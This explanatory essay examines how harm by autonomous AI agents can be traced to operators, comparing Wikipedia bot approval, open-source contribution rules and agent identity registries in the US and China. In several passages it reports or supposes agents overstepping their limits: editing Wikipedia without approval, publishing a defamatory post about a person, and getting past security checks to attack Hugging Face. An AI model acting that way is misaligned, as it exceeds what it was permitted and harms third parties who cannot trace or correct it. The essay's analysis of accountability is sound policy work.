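Wikipedia publishes its full edit history, so researchers can study how its approved bots affect each other, which is difficult where such a history isn't public. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined ten years of reverts, or edits that undo earlier ones, on 13 language editions. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The researchers concluded that even harmless,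 well-meant bots can get into long and pointless conflicts.

Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis the same year and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They read the notes that bots leave with each edit and the discussions in which editors had approved the work. Most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. Many of the bots were updating links between the same article in different languages. If someone renamed an article and later changed the name back, one bot would update a link and another would restore the old one, and each edit was correct when it was made. When Wikipedia moved these links to a central database in 2013, bots removed huge numbers of links that other bots had added, as editors had agreed they should. Geiger and Halfaker found that real conflicts did occur but were rare.

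When one Wikipedia bot undid another's edit, Tsvetkova and colleagues treated it as a sign of conflict, while Geiger and Halfaker asked what each operator had been trying to do. Geiger and Halfaker's reading is more convincing because it explains why a bot might take months to "retaliate". It also suggests that a court should be slow to infer harm from a log showing that one operator's agent repeatedly undid the work of another operator's agent.

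Geiger and Halfaker could tell maintenance from a fight only because Wikipedia's bot operators had to explain themselves in public. If two unapproved AI agents had made the same edits, there would have been no approval pages to read, and it would have been much harder to tell the difference.

### An agent without a licence

In early March 2026, a volunteer noticed several new articles by an account called TomWikiAssist. According to ForkLog, the agent admitted at once that it was an AI when the volunteer asked. An editor then blocked it as an unapproved bot. By then it had been editing for weeks. Gizmodo quotes a post on the agent's own blog: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair."

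The old rule covered this case, but editors disagreed about whether it would cover the next one. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that some thought the ban on "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents, while others saw a gap. The ban mostly concerns speed and volume, and an agent can easily edit as slowly as a person. Later that month, editors settled part of the question by banning text generated by language models from articles, except for suggested improvements to an editor's own writing. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, Kitson (2026) reported that Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that the site didn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly.

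The editor who blocked TomWikiAssist thought Wikipedia was lucky that the agent was open about what it was, since others have reason to hide it. OpenAI's agents, for example, edited without approval, and the Wikimedia Foundation found them only months later.

### How many people were on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents would post and people would only watch. Soon afterwards, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that its database was open to anyone. The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register or check that an account belonged to an AI.

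Many of those agents may never have posted, so the average is a poor guide to how many a typical owner was actually running. But anyone who did run 88 agents could not have meaningfully monitored them.

People were also behind much of what the agents appeared to do. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a huge amount of obviously human activity on the site posing as AI behaviour. The Tsinghua University estimate that Shambaugh cited put the share at 54%, based on the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an account that posts irregularly probably has a person prompting it. The same research found that four accounts wrote about a third of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell below 1%.

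Timing is an imperfect clue. A person can prompt an agent without posing as one, and an agent that posts at regular intervals may be following a script its owner wrote in detail. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much of the activity the owners intended. It does weaken an operator's claim that an agent on such a site must have acted alone, because human direction was common there.

### What open-source projects now ask for

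Open-source projects face a similar problem with code, and most of the prominent rules they have adopted make a person responsible for each contribution. When Matplotlib turned MJ Rathbun away, it already required a human who could show that they understood the change. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building software, adopted a policy in January 2026 that lets people use AI but expects them to read the result and answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, an AI agent may not sign the statement that certifies a contributor's right to submit code. The human submitter must sign it and take full responsibility, and a separate line records which AI tool helped.

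Other projects have gone further. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, decided in 2025 to refuse code they believe came from an AI, mainly because of doubts about copyright. At the end of January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Fewer than 5% of the reports they received in 2025 described real flaws, and volunteers had to read all of them. The developer of Ghostty, a program for typing commands, built a system in which an existing member has to vouch for newcomers before the project will consider their code.

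These rules show what maintainers want but are poor evidence of how contributors behave, because someone who submits an agent's code without disclosing it may look just like someone who wrote the code themselves. A strict ban may even discourage disclosure, since contributors who admit to using AI have their work rejected.

### Volunteers, reputations and strangers

Wikipedia enforces all six duties on approved bots, but its software makes two of them unusually easy. The site records every edit, so an operator can't lose or alter the evidence, and anyone can usually undo a bad edit with a few clicks. Open-source projects mainly enforce the duties to say who is responsible and to watch the agent. They can reject code and close accounts, but matplotlib had no way to make MJ Rathbun's operator repair anything. Robots.txt by itself covers only the duty concerning limits.

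Volunteers do most of the enforcement, and agents have added to their work. Ellia Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's ban on generated text, told Reporters' Lab (2026) that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a scale no human editor could. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), Lebleu discussed how volunteers have had to deal with unreliable citations and keep changing how they detect AI-written text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a policy that lets administrators delete some AI-generated articles quickly, without debate. Editors adopted it to reduce the work, but someone still has to find the articles.

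Requiring operators to get approval in advance is fairer than cleaning up afterwards, because they must do some of the work before imposing on anyone, but it works only on those who apply.

Bot operators on Wikipedia don't have to give their legal names, and many are known only by an account name. Their accounts still matter to them, because an operator may have spent years earning the standing that the policy requires, and other editors will remember a bot that went wrong. Someone who points an agent at the site from a new account has nothing comparable to lose, and can open another account if an administrator blocks the first. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over operators themselves, and Wikipedia's sanctions apply only on the site.

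Koster's rules relied on similar conditions. There were few robots, he kept a public list of them, and an owner who behaved badly risked a complaint to somebody who controlled the machine. An anonymous hobbyist with a rented server has no employer to receive such a complaint. Even a company that wants to help may struggle to find out which of its agents caused a problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys, which don't distinguish one agent from another.

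Cryptographic signatures could let a host recognise an agent reliably, but if operators can easily replace a signature, it restrains them no more than an account does. Ghostty's vouching system is meant to make a contributor's reputation matter again, but it also excludes honest newcomers who don't know anyone yet, whom volunteer projects need.

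## Agent identifiers and registries: designs and early use

Identity binding means checking who a person is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a car's number plate. A pedestrian who sees a car drive off after an accident can write down the plate, and the police can look up the owner. The link need not be public, just as anyone can read a number plate but only some people can look up the owner's name.

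Identifying an agent is harder than identifying a car by its number plate, because software is much easier to copy. To help a third party who has been harmed, an agent identifier must show that an agent acted, show which agent it was, and lead to a person who is accountable for it. It must still do this after someone has copied the agent or tried to forge the identifier.

### One complaint, from the post to the operator

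Suppose a plumber finds a post on a trade directory that falsely accuses her of stealing from a customer. She complains, and the directory's staff search their logs for the request that created the post. If an agent signed the request, the log contains a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. Software can check the signature against the matching public key almost instantly.

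This step fails if the directory accepts unsigned posts or has deleted its logs. Even when it succeeds, it may prove less than the plumber needs. If the signature covers only the visit to the site, the directory has only its own records to show what the agent wrote. No signature can prove that software wrote the accusation, because a person with the key could have typed it.

The staff then ask a registry which agent uses the key and whether anyone had cancelled the key before the post appeared. The answer will mislead them if someone has stolen the key, and it may also be too vague. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system in which an agent can share its key with the helper agents it creates, so the key identifies only the group.

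The registry links the agent to a person, but the link is only as reliable as the identity check at sign-up. An operator can pay someone else to register. Some researchers expect a black market in verified accounts because they think every real-name scheme has produced one.

Someone must now decide whether to give the plumber the operator's name, which she may not need. If she mainly wants the post taken down, the registry could forward her complaint and suspend the agent if the operator doesn't reply. With such a service, Scott Shambaugh would not have had to publish an appeal to every OpenClaw user. If she wants damages, she needs the name in order to sue, and a court order to disclose it may cost more than her claim is worth.

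Even if someone harmed by an agent's post knows the operator's name, she doesn't yet know who was at fault. An outsider might have hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a web page. She would still have to prove that the operator was careless, and for that she would want a record of what the operator had allowed the agent to do.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) considers a more complicated case, in which one agent creates several others to make scam phone calls. Each caller's identifier includes a link to the agent that created it, so the police can follow the links back to the user. The researchers concede that the police could have traced internet addresses instead, and that identifiers might only save time. An identifier would make more difference to the plumber, because she has no police powers.

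### Thirty years of proposals

Curtis Karnow, a lawyer, proposed a "Turing registry" in a 1996 article on liability for distributed artificial intelligence. A developer would submit an agent to the registry for certification and pay a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence, which Karnow took as a measure of its risk. Websites would admit only certified agents. If a certified agent was involved in an accident, the registry would pay the victim without determining who was at fault or exactly how the agent had caused the harm.

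Karnow's plan would suit the plumber, who would only need to show that a certified agent was involved. But it would be harder to run now, because certification covers the agent as the insurer examined it, and the operator may change the agent later the same day. An agent's intelligence is also a crude basis for its premium, since even a simple price monitor can bring down a server.

Later designs concentrate on information and leave payment to the courts. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed combining identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. The logs matter because an identifier alone does not show what happened.

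*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's continuous session with it. The identifier comes with attributes such as test results, earlier incidents, and links to any agents that the instance created or that created it. Chan and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history.

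They also consider three kinds of forgery. Ordinary web encryption prevents an attacker from altering an identifier on its way to the recipient. The issuer's digital signature prevents an attacker from inventing an identifier and attributing it to a trusted issuer. An attacker could also attach a genuine identifier to a different agent, which is harder to prevent because the identifier must be tied to each separate output.

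*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show what an operator has allowed its agent to do. It extends the technology behind "log in with" buttons, which lets one website act for a user on another. The user signs a token that names the agent, lists what it may do and sets an expiry date. If the agent that attacked the plumber had carried such a token, she could have checked whether its operator had authorised it to post reviews at all. That would help considerably in distinguishing a careless operator from an unlucky one.

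These tokens work best when a person instructs one agent directly. Otsuka and colleagues find that no deployed standard lets an outsider check a longer chain, in which one agent passes part of its job to a second and the second to a third. Each step should narrow what the next agent may do, but a host has no standard way to confirm this.

Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School has proposed tiered registration modelled on company law, which requires little of a sole trader and a great deal of a company that sells shares to the public. Similarly, an agent that tidied its owner's files might need no registration, while one that traded with thousands of strangers would need a detailed public entry. The tiers would have to depend on what an agent can do to other people, because a hobbyist's agent can libel someone as easily as a bank's can.

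*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more ambitious legal registry. It would link every registered agent to one or more legal persons and attach machine-readable rules that software checks before each act. Withdrawing the agent's registered authority would work as a "legal kill switch". This design goes well beyond tracing, and it requires somebody to translate law into rules that software can apply correctly. The plumber could find out whom to contact from a much simpler registry.

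### Counting something that can be copied

Suppose an operator starts a bug-fixing agent in January, rewrites its personality file in February, moves it to another company's model in March, and makes ten copies in April. Counting by model gives two agents, with the second starting in March. Counting by personality also gives two, but the second starts in February. Eleven programs are running in April, and the operator is the same throughout.

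Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model, an agent's configuration, a running program, and the permission a person has granted. They think confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. For instance, a certificate for a running program can prove that the expected program sent a request, but it can't guarantee what the program will do next.

Chan and colleagues suggest some working rules. A saved session that the user reopens should keep its old identifier, since its history still helps explain its behaviour. If the user splits a session into two branches, each branch should get its own identifier, linked to the original. A model retrained for a special purpose should get a new identifier linked to the old one. But the rules depend on a company being able to see these changes, and a user can escape them by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

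*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that would make it easier to detect when an operator secretly changes an agent's model. It combines a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited grant of authority from a person. If an operator built a good reputation with one model and then secretly switched to a malicious one, the new model's behaviour would no longer match the record. An honest upgrade would also cause a mismatch, so MJ Rathbun's operator, who switched between several companies' models, would have had to update the record each time.

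In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Salib and Goldstein distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out an AI that persists over time with fairly stable goals, so that the law can respond to that AI itself. They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. They expect AIs that control a corporation's money to be careful about whom they share control with, so that these corporations would come to correspond to stable agents.

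That expectation assumes that agents care about keeping resources, and the legal change is a large one to base on that assumption. Thin identification is enough for the plumber. All eleven programs have the same operator, and she can sue that person without knowing which program libelled her.

The count matters for other purposes. If each agent needs a $10,000 bond, an operator who describes eleven programs as eleven agents must deposit $110,000, while one who describes them as a single agent with ten helpers deposits $10,000. Charging for what the programs do, such as the number of posts or payments they make, would remove the incentive to undercount agents. Operators also need a precise count to stop the harm, because it continues if they shut down only ten of the eleven programs.

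### What exists in late 2026

Since 2025, engineers at the IETF have been developing Web Bot Auth, a method for signing an agent's requests to websites. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website, and signs each request with the secret one. The signature specifies the site it is for and when it expires, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or after that time. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT's agent this way. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's cloud business support the method for the sites they serve.

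A signature of this kind usually identifies the company that runs the service. If ChatGPT's agent had attacked the plumber, the directory's operators would know to ask OpenAI, and only OpenAI could say which customer was responsible. A shop that ran its own price monitor could sign with its own key, and an overloaded host would know which website's owner to complain to. But that owner may be anonymous too, since Web Bot Auth doesn't require an identity check.

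Payment networks have begun to register or approve agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives each a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has agreed to. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, uses signed requests to tell a shop that Visa has approved the agent. In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, a tiny number for a network that handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. Every transaction in these systems has a bank behind it, so a cheated shop has someone to turn to, but they don't help someone whom an agent harms without buying anything.

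The American standards body, NIST, is at an earlier stage. One of its centres launched a standards initiative for AI agents in February 2026, and another published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the concept paper listed five areas of work but gave no guidance on implementing them. Only 21.9% of organisations in the survey they cite on shared access keys treated their agents as having separate identities, so most would have to change a lot before any NIST standard could help a complainant.

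China has moved fastest, and on 26 June it published seven national documents on connecting agents, including one on identity codes. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the government wants a unified system for managing all agents' identities. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (SESEC, 2026) describes the documents as guidance, issued while no international consensus exists. But the identity-code standard is due to become mandatory, according to *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture* (Ma, 2026).

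By late July the organisers had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in important industries, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (王 and 夏, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster. That is a small start compared with the number of agents registered on Moltbook alone, and the recipients were probably companies with reason to cooperate.

Other Chinese schemes have followed quickly. A government research academy runs a trial network that registers agents and checks their identities, and in September Xiamen became its second city after Beijing. 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that six applications joined at the launch there. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes a platform that China's domain registry and Alibaba Cloud introduced in October. It anchors an agent's identity in a domain name, uses two certificates, and records each registration in a log that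 nobody can alter undetected. In November the organisers of a forum in Wuzhen announced another registration platform, according to 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过* (2026). If an injured third party has to work out which of several registers lists an agent, they are not much better off than with no register at all, so links between the registers will matter as much as the number of codes issued.

| System | What a host learns | Who can identify the operator | Known use |
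|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whose key signed the request | The company that holds the key, if it kept records | Several large companies support it |
| Card networks' credentials | That the network has approved the agent | The network and the customer's bank | Hundreds of purchases reported by Visa in December 2025 |
| China's identity codes | A unique code for the agent | Whoever keeps the register of codes | More than 2,000 codes by July 2026 |
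| China's split-knowledge system | That a verified person is behind the agent | A legal authority that compels two state agencies | No figures in the account its builders gave before launch |

### China's split-knowledge system

The system that He and colleagues describe is meant to make operators traceable without telling any website who they are. The team built and runs the system, wrote about it ahead of a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, and is unusually frank about its weaknesses.

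To register an agent, a person opens an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app passes them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their face. The ministry then confirms to the center that the person is real and gives it a reference number, but not a name. Each organisation gets a different number for the same person, so the numbers can't be used to match people across services. Companies go through a separate check against the register of organisations.

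The person then links each agent to this verified identity. The agent creates its own keys, and the center records the public key beside the reference number and issues a credential stating that a verified person is behind the agent. When a website requires proof, the agent generates a new proof from the credential, and the website stores that proof. The website receives the agent's identifier but not the person's name.

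As a result, only the ministry knows the name behind each reference number, and only the center knows which agents belong to it. To identify an agent's operator, a legal authority compels the center to hand over the number and then compels the ministry to say whose it is. A thief or corrupt employee who got into only one of the databases could not link an agent to its operator.

The separation is legal and organisational. Both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both. The system does not notify the person whose name the authority obtains. Each agency may keep a log of its own step, but no oversight body can at present join the two logs to check whether the authorities are unmasking people improperly, and allowing one to do so would create a new party that knew both halves.

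The privacy protections also make it harder for victims to act. The plumber could not identify the operator herself, however good her evidence, because only a lawful investigation can start a trace. That may be acceptable for a large fraud, but a customer who had lost a place in a Pilates class would also have to persuade an official to use two legal orders on the case. A website could not permanently ban the person either, because they could register a new agent. The center can block all of a person's agents at once, but its rules allow this only when an authorised government agency formally asks.

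### Objections and replies

Some people have good reasons to hide their identity. A nurse might use an agent to publish evidence about her hospital, and a small trader might not want every marketplace to know who is behind its bids. Even an identifier with no name attached can expose someone. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activity may reveal its user, and that websites could track an identifier across sites as they do cookies. Using a different identifier on each site would make tracking harder, but sites would then not learn of complaints made about the agent elsewhere.

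Supporters reply that a registry can keep names from the public and businesses. He and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. The user can hold the identity documents, as in the European Union's digital wallet, but can refuse to reveal anything after doing harm. The state can hold them, as in China. Several bodies can also each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that, for example, three out of five must cooperate to reveal a name. He and colleagues concede that this last method resists abuse better than their own, though it is harder to run and the state would probably appoint the bodies.

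They would choose according to whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to the operator, and they advise against a state-held record wherever courts can't restrain those who use it. They decline to say whether China passes that test. The test is a good one, and it implies that a registry that is safe in one country could be dangerous in another. But the nurse still has a problem even where courts work well, because a hospital can sue too. The case for letting her stay unregistered is much stronger than the case for letting someone whose agent moves other people's money do so.

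Registration also takes hobbyists time, and perhaps money. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls a web address, so a similar certificate for an agent would lead the plumber only to a web address. A real identity check takes some effort, though the Chinese system requires it once per person, not once per agent. Most hobbyists already accept a similar check to open a bank account. The people who object most are likely to include some of those whom victims most need to find.

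Large hosts could use identifiers to shut out rivals, as they could with the labels at issue between Amazon and Perplexity. One remedy is a credential that shows a verified person is behind an agent without naming the company that made it. The host could then pursue abuse without being able to tell which agents are a competitor's. A dominant host could still reject every agent, or accept credentials only from its own partners, so smaller developers would also need a competition rule.

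No registry will contain every agent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, note that anyone can modify and use a downloadable model without its developer's oversight, and warn that people can remove or forge the marks developers put on AI-generated content. Such models are now viable substitutes for commercial ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best of them about three months behind the best commercial models.

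A bank or a directory can demand an identifier before accepting a payment or a post from an agent, wherever the model runs. This works for accounts and payments, but not for pages that anyone can read. It also fails when agents pass for human visitors. And it would not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they got in through flaws that let them bypass such checks.

A stolen identifier can do more damage than a missing one, because it points to somebody innocent. Chan and colleagues worry that people who rely too heavily on identifiers will accuse users who lack the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong. Short-lived signatures and quick cancellation limit what a thief can do, but they don't help when an outsider hijacks the agent itself, because every signature is then genuine. A court could reasonably treat an identifier as a reason to ask the registered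 operator for an explanation and records. If it treated the identifier as proof of fault, operators who had followed the rules by registering could be held responsible for what a thief or hijacker did.

### Requiring, admitting or penalising

The simplest rule to state is one a legislature could pass requiring every operator to register. It would give honest operators a clear duty and victims one place to look. But the authorities could punish unregistered operators only after finding them, which is the problem registration was supposed to solve. The penalties would fall mostly on people who hadn't heard of the rule. The rule would also cover millions of agents that never affect a stranger, and it would create a list that a later government could use for other purposes.

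If registration is a condition of entry, agents are checked when they try to act. Operators who want access then have a reason to comply, and nobody has to search for those who don't. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. Chan and colleagues instead recommend limited experiments, aimed at large payments and contact with real people, and would admit unidentified agents under restrictions such as a lower limit on requests. Wikipedia already has a stricter entry condition, which is that bots must be approved.

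Entry conditions work only if hosts can enforce them, and a large bank can do that far more easily than a volunteer who runs a village wiki. Shared software could do most of the checking for small sites. Hosts also have to be selective about which credential issuers they accept. If they accept any issuer, the worst operators will go to the laxest one, as robocallers found phone companies willing to sign their calls.

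The third approach lets operators stay unregistered but makes those who do pay more if their agents do harm. A registered operator might owe damages only for carelessness, while an unregistered one would be strictly liable or owe a multiple of the loss, to offset the lower chance of being traced. This approach doesn't require blocking unregistered agents or building a universal registry, and the nurse could still decide that anonymity was worth the risk.

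The threat of triple damages affects only unregistered operators who have heard of it, have money to lose and think somebody might find them. It could also discourage unregistered operators from identifying themselves. MJ Rathbun's operator, who came forward after an offer of anonymity, might have kept quiet if triple damages had been likely. A court could reduce that risk by waiving the extra damages for operators who identified themselves promptly, stopped the agent and preserved its records.
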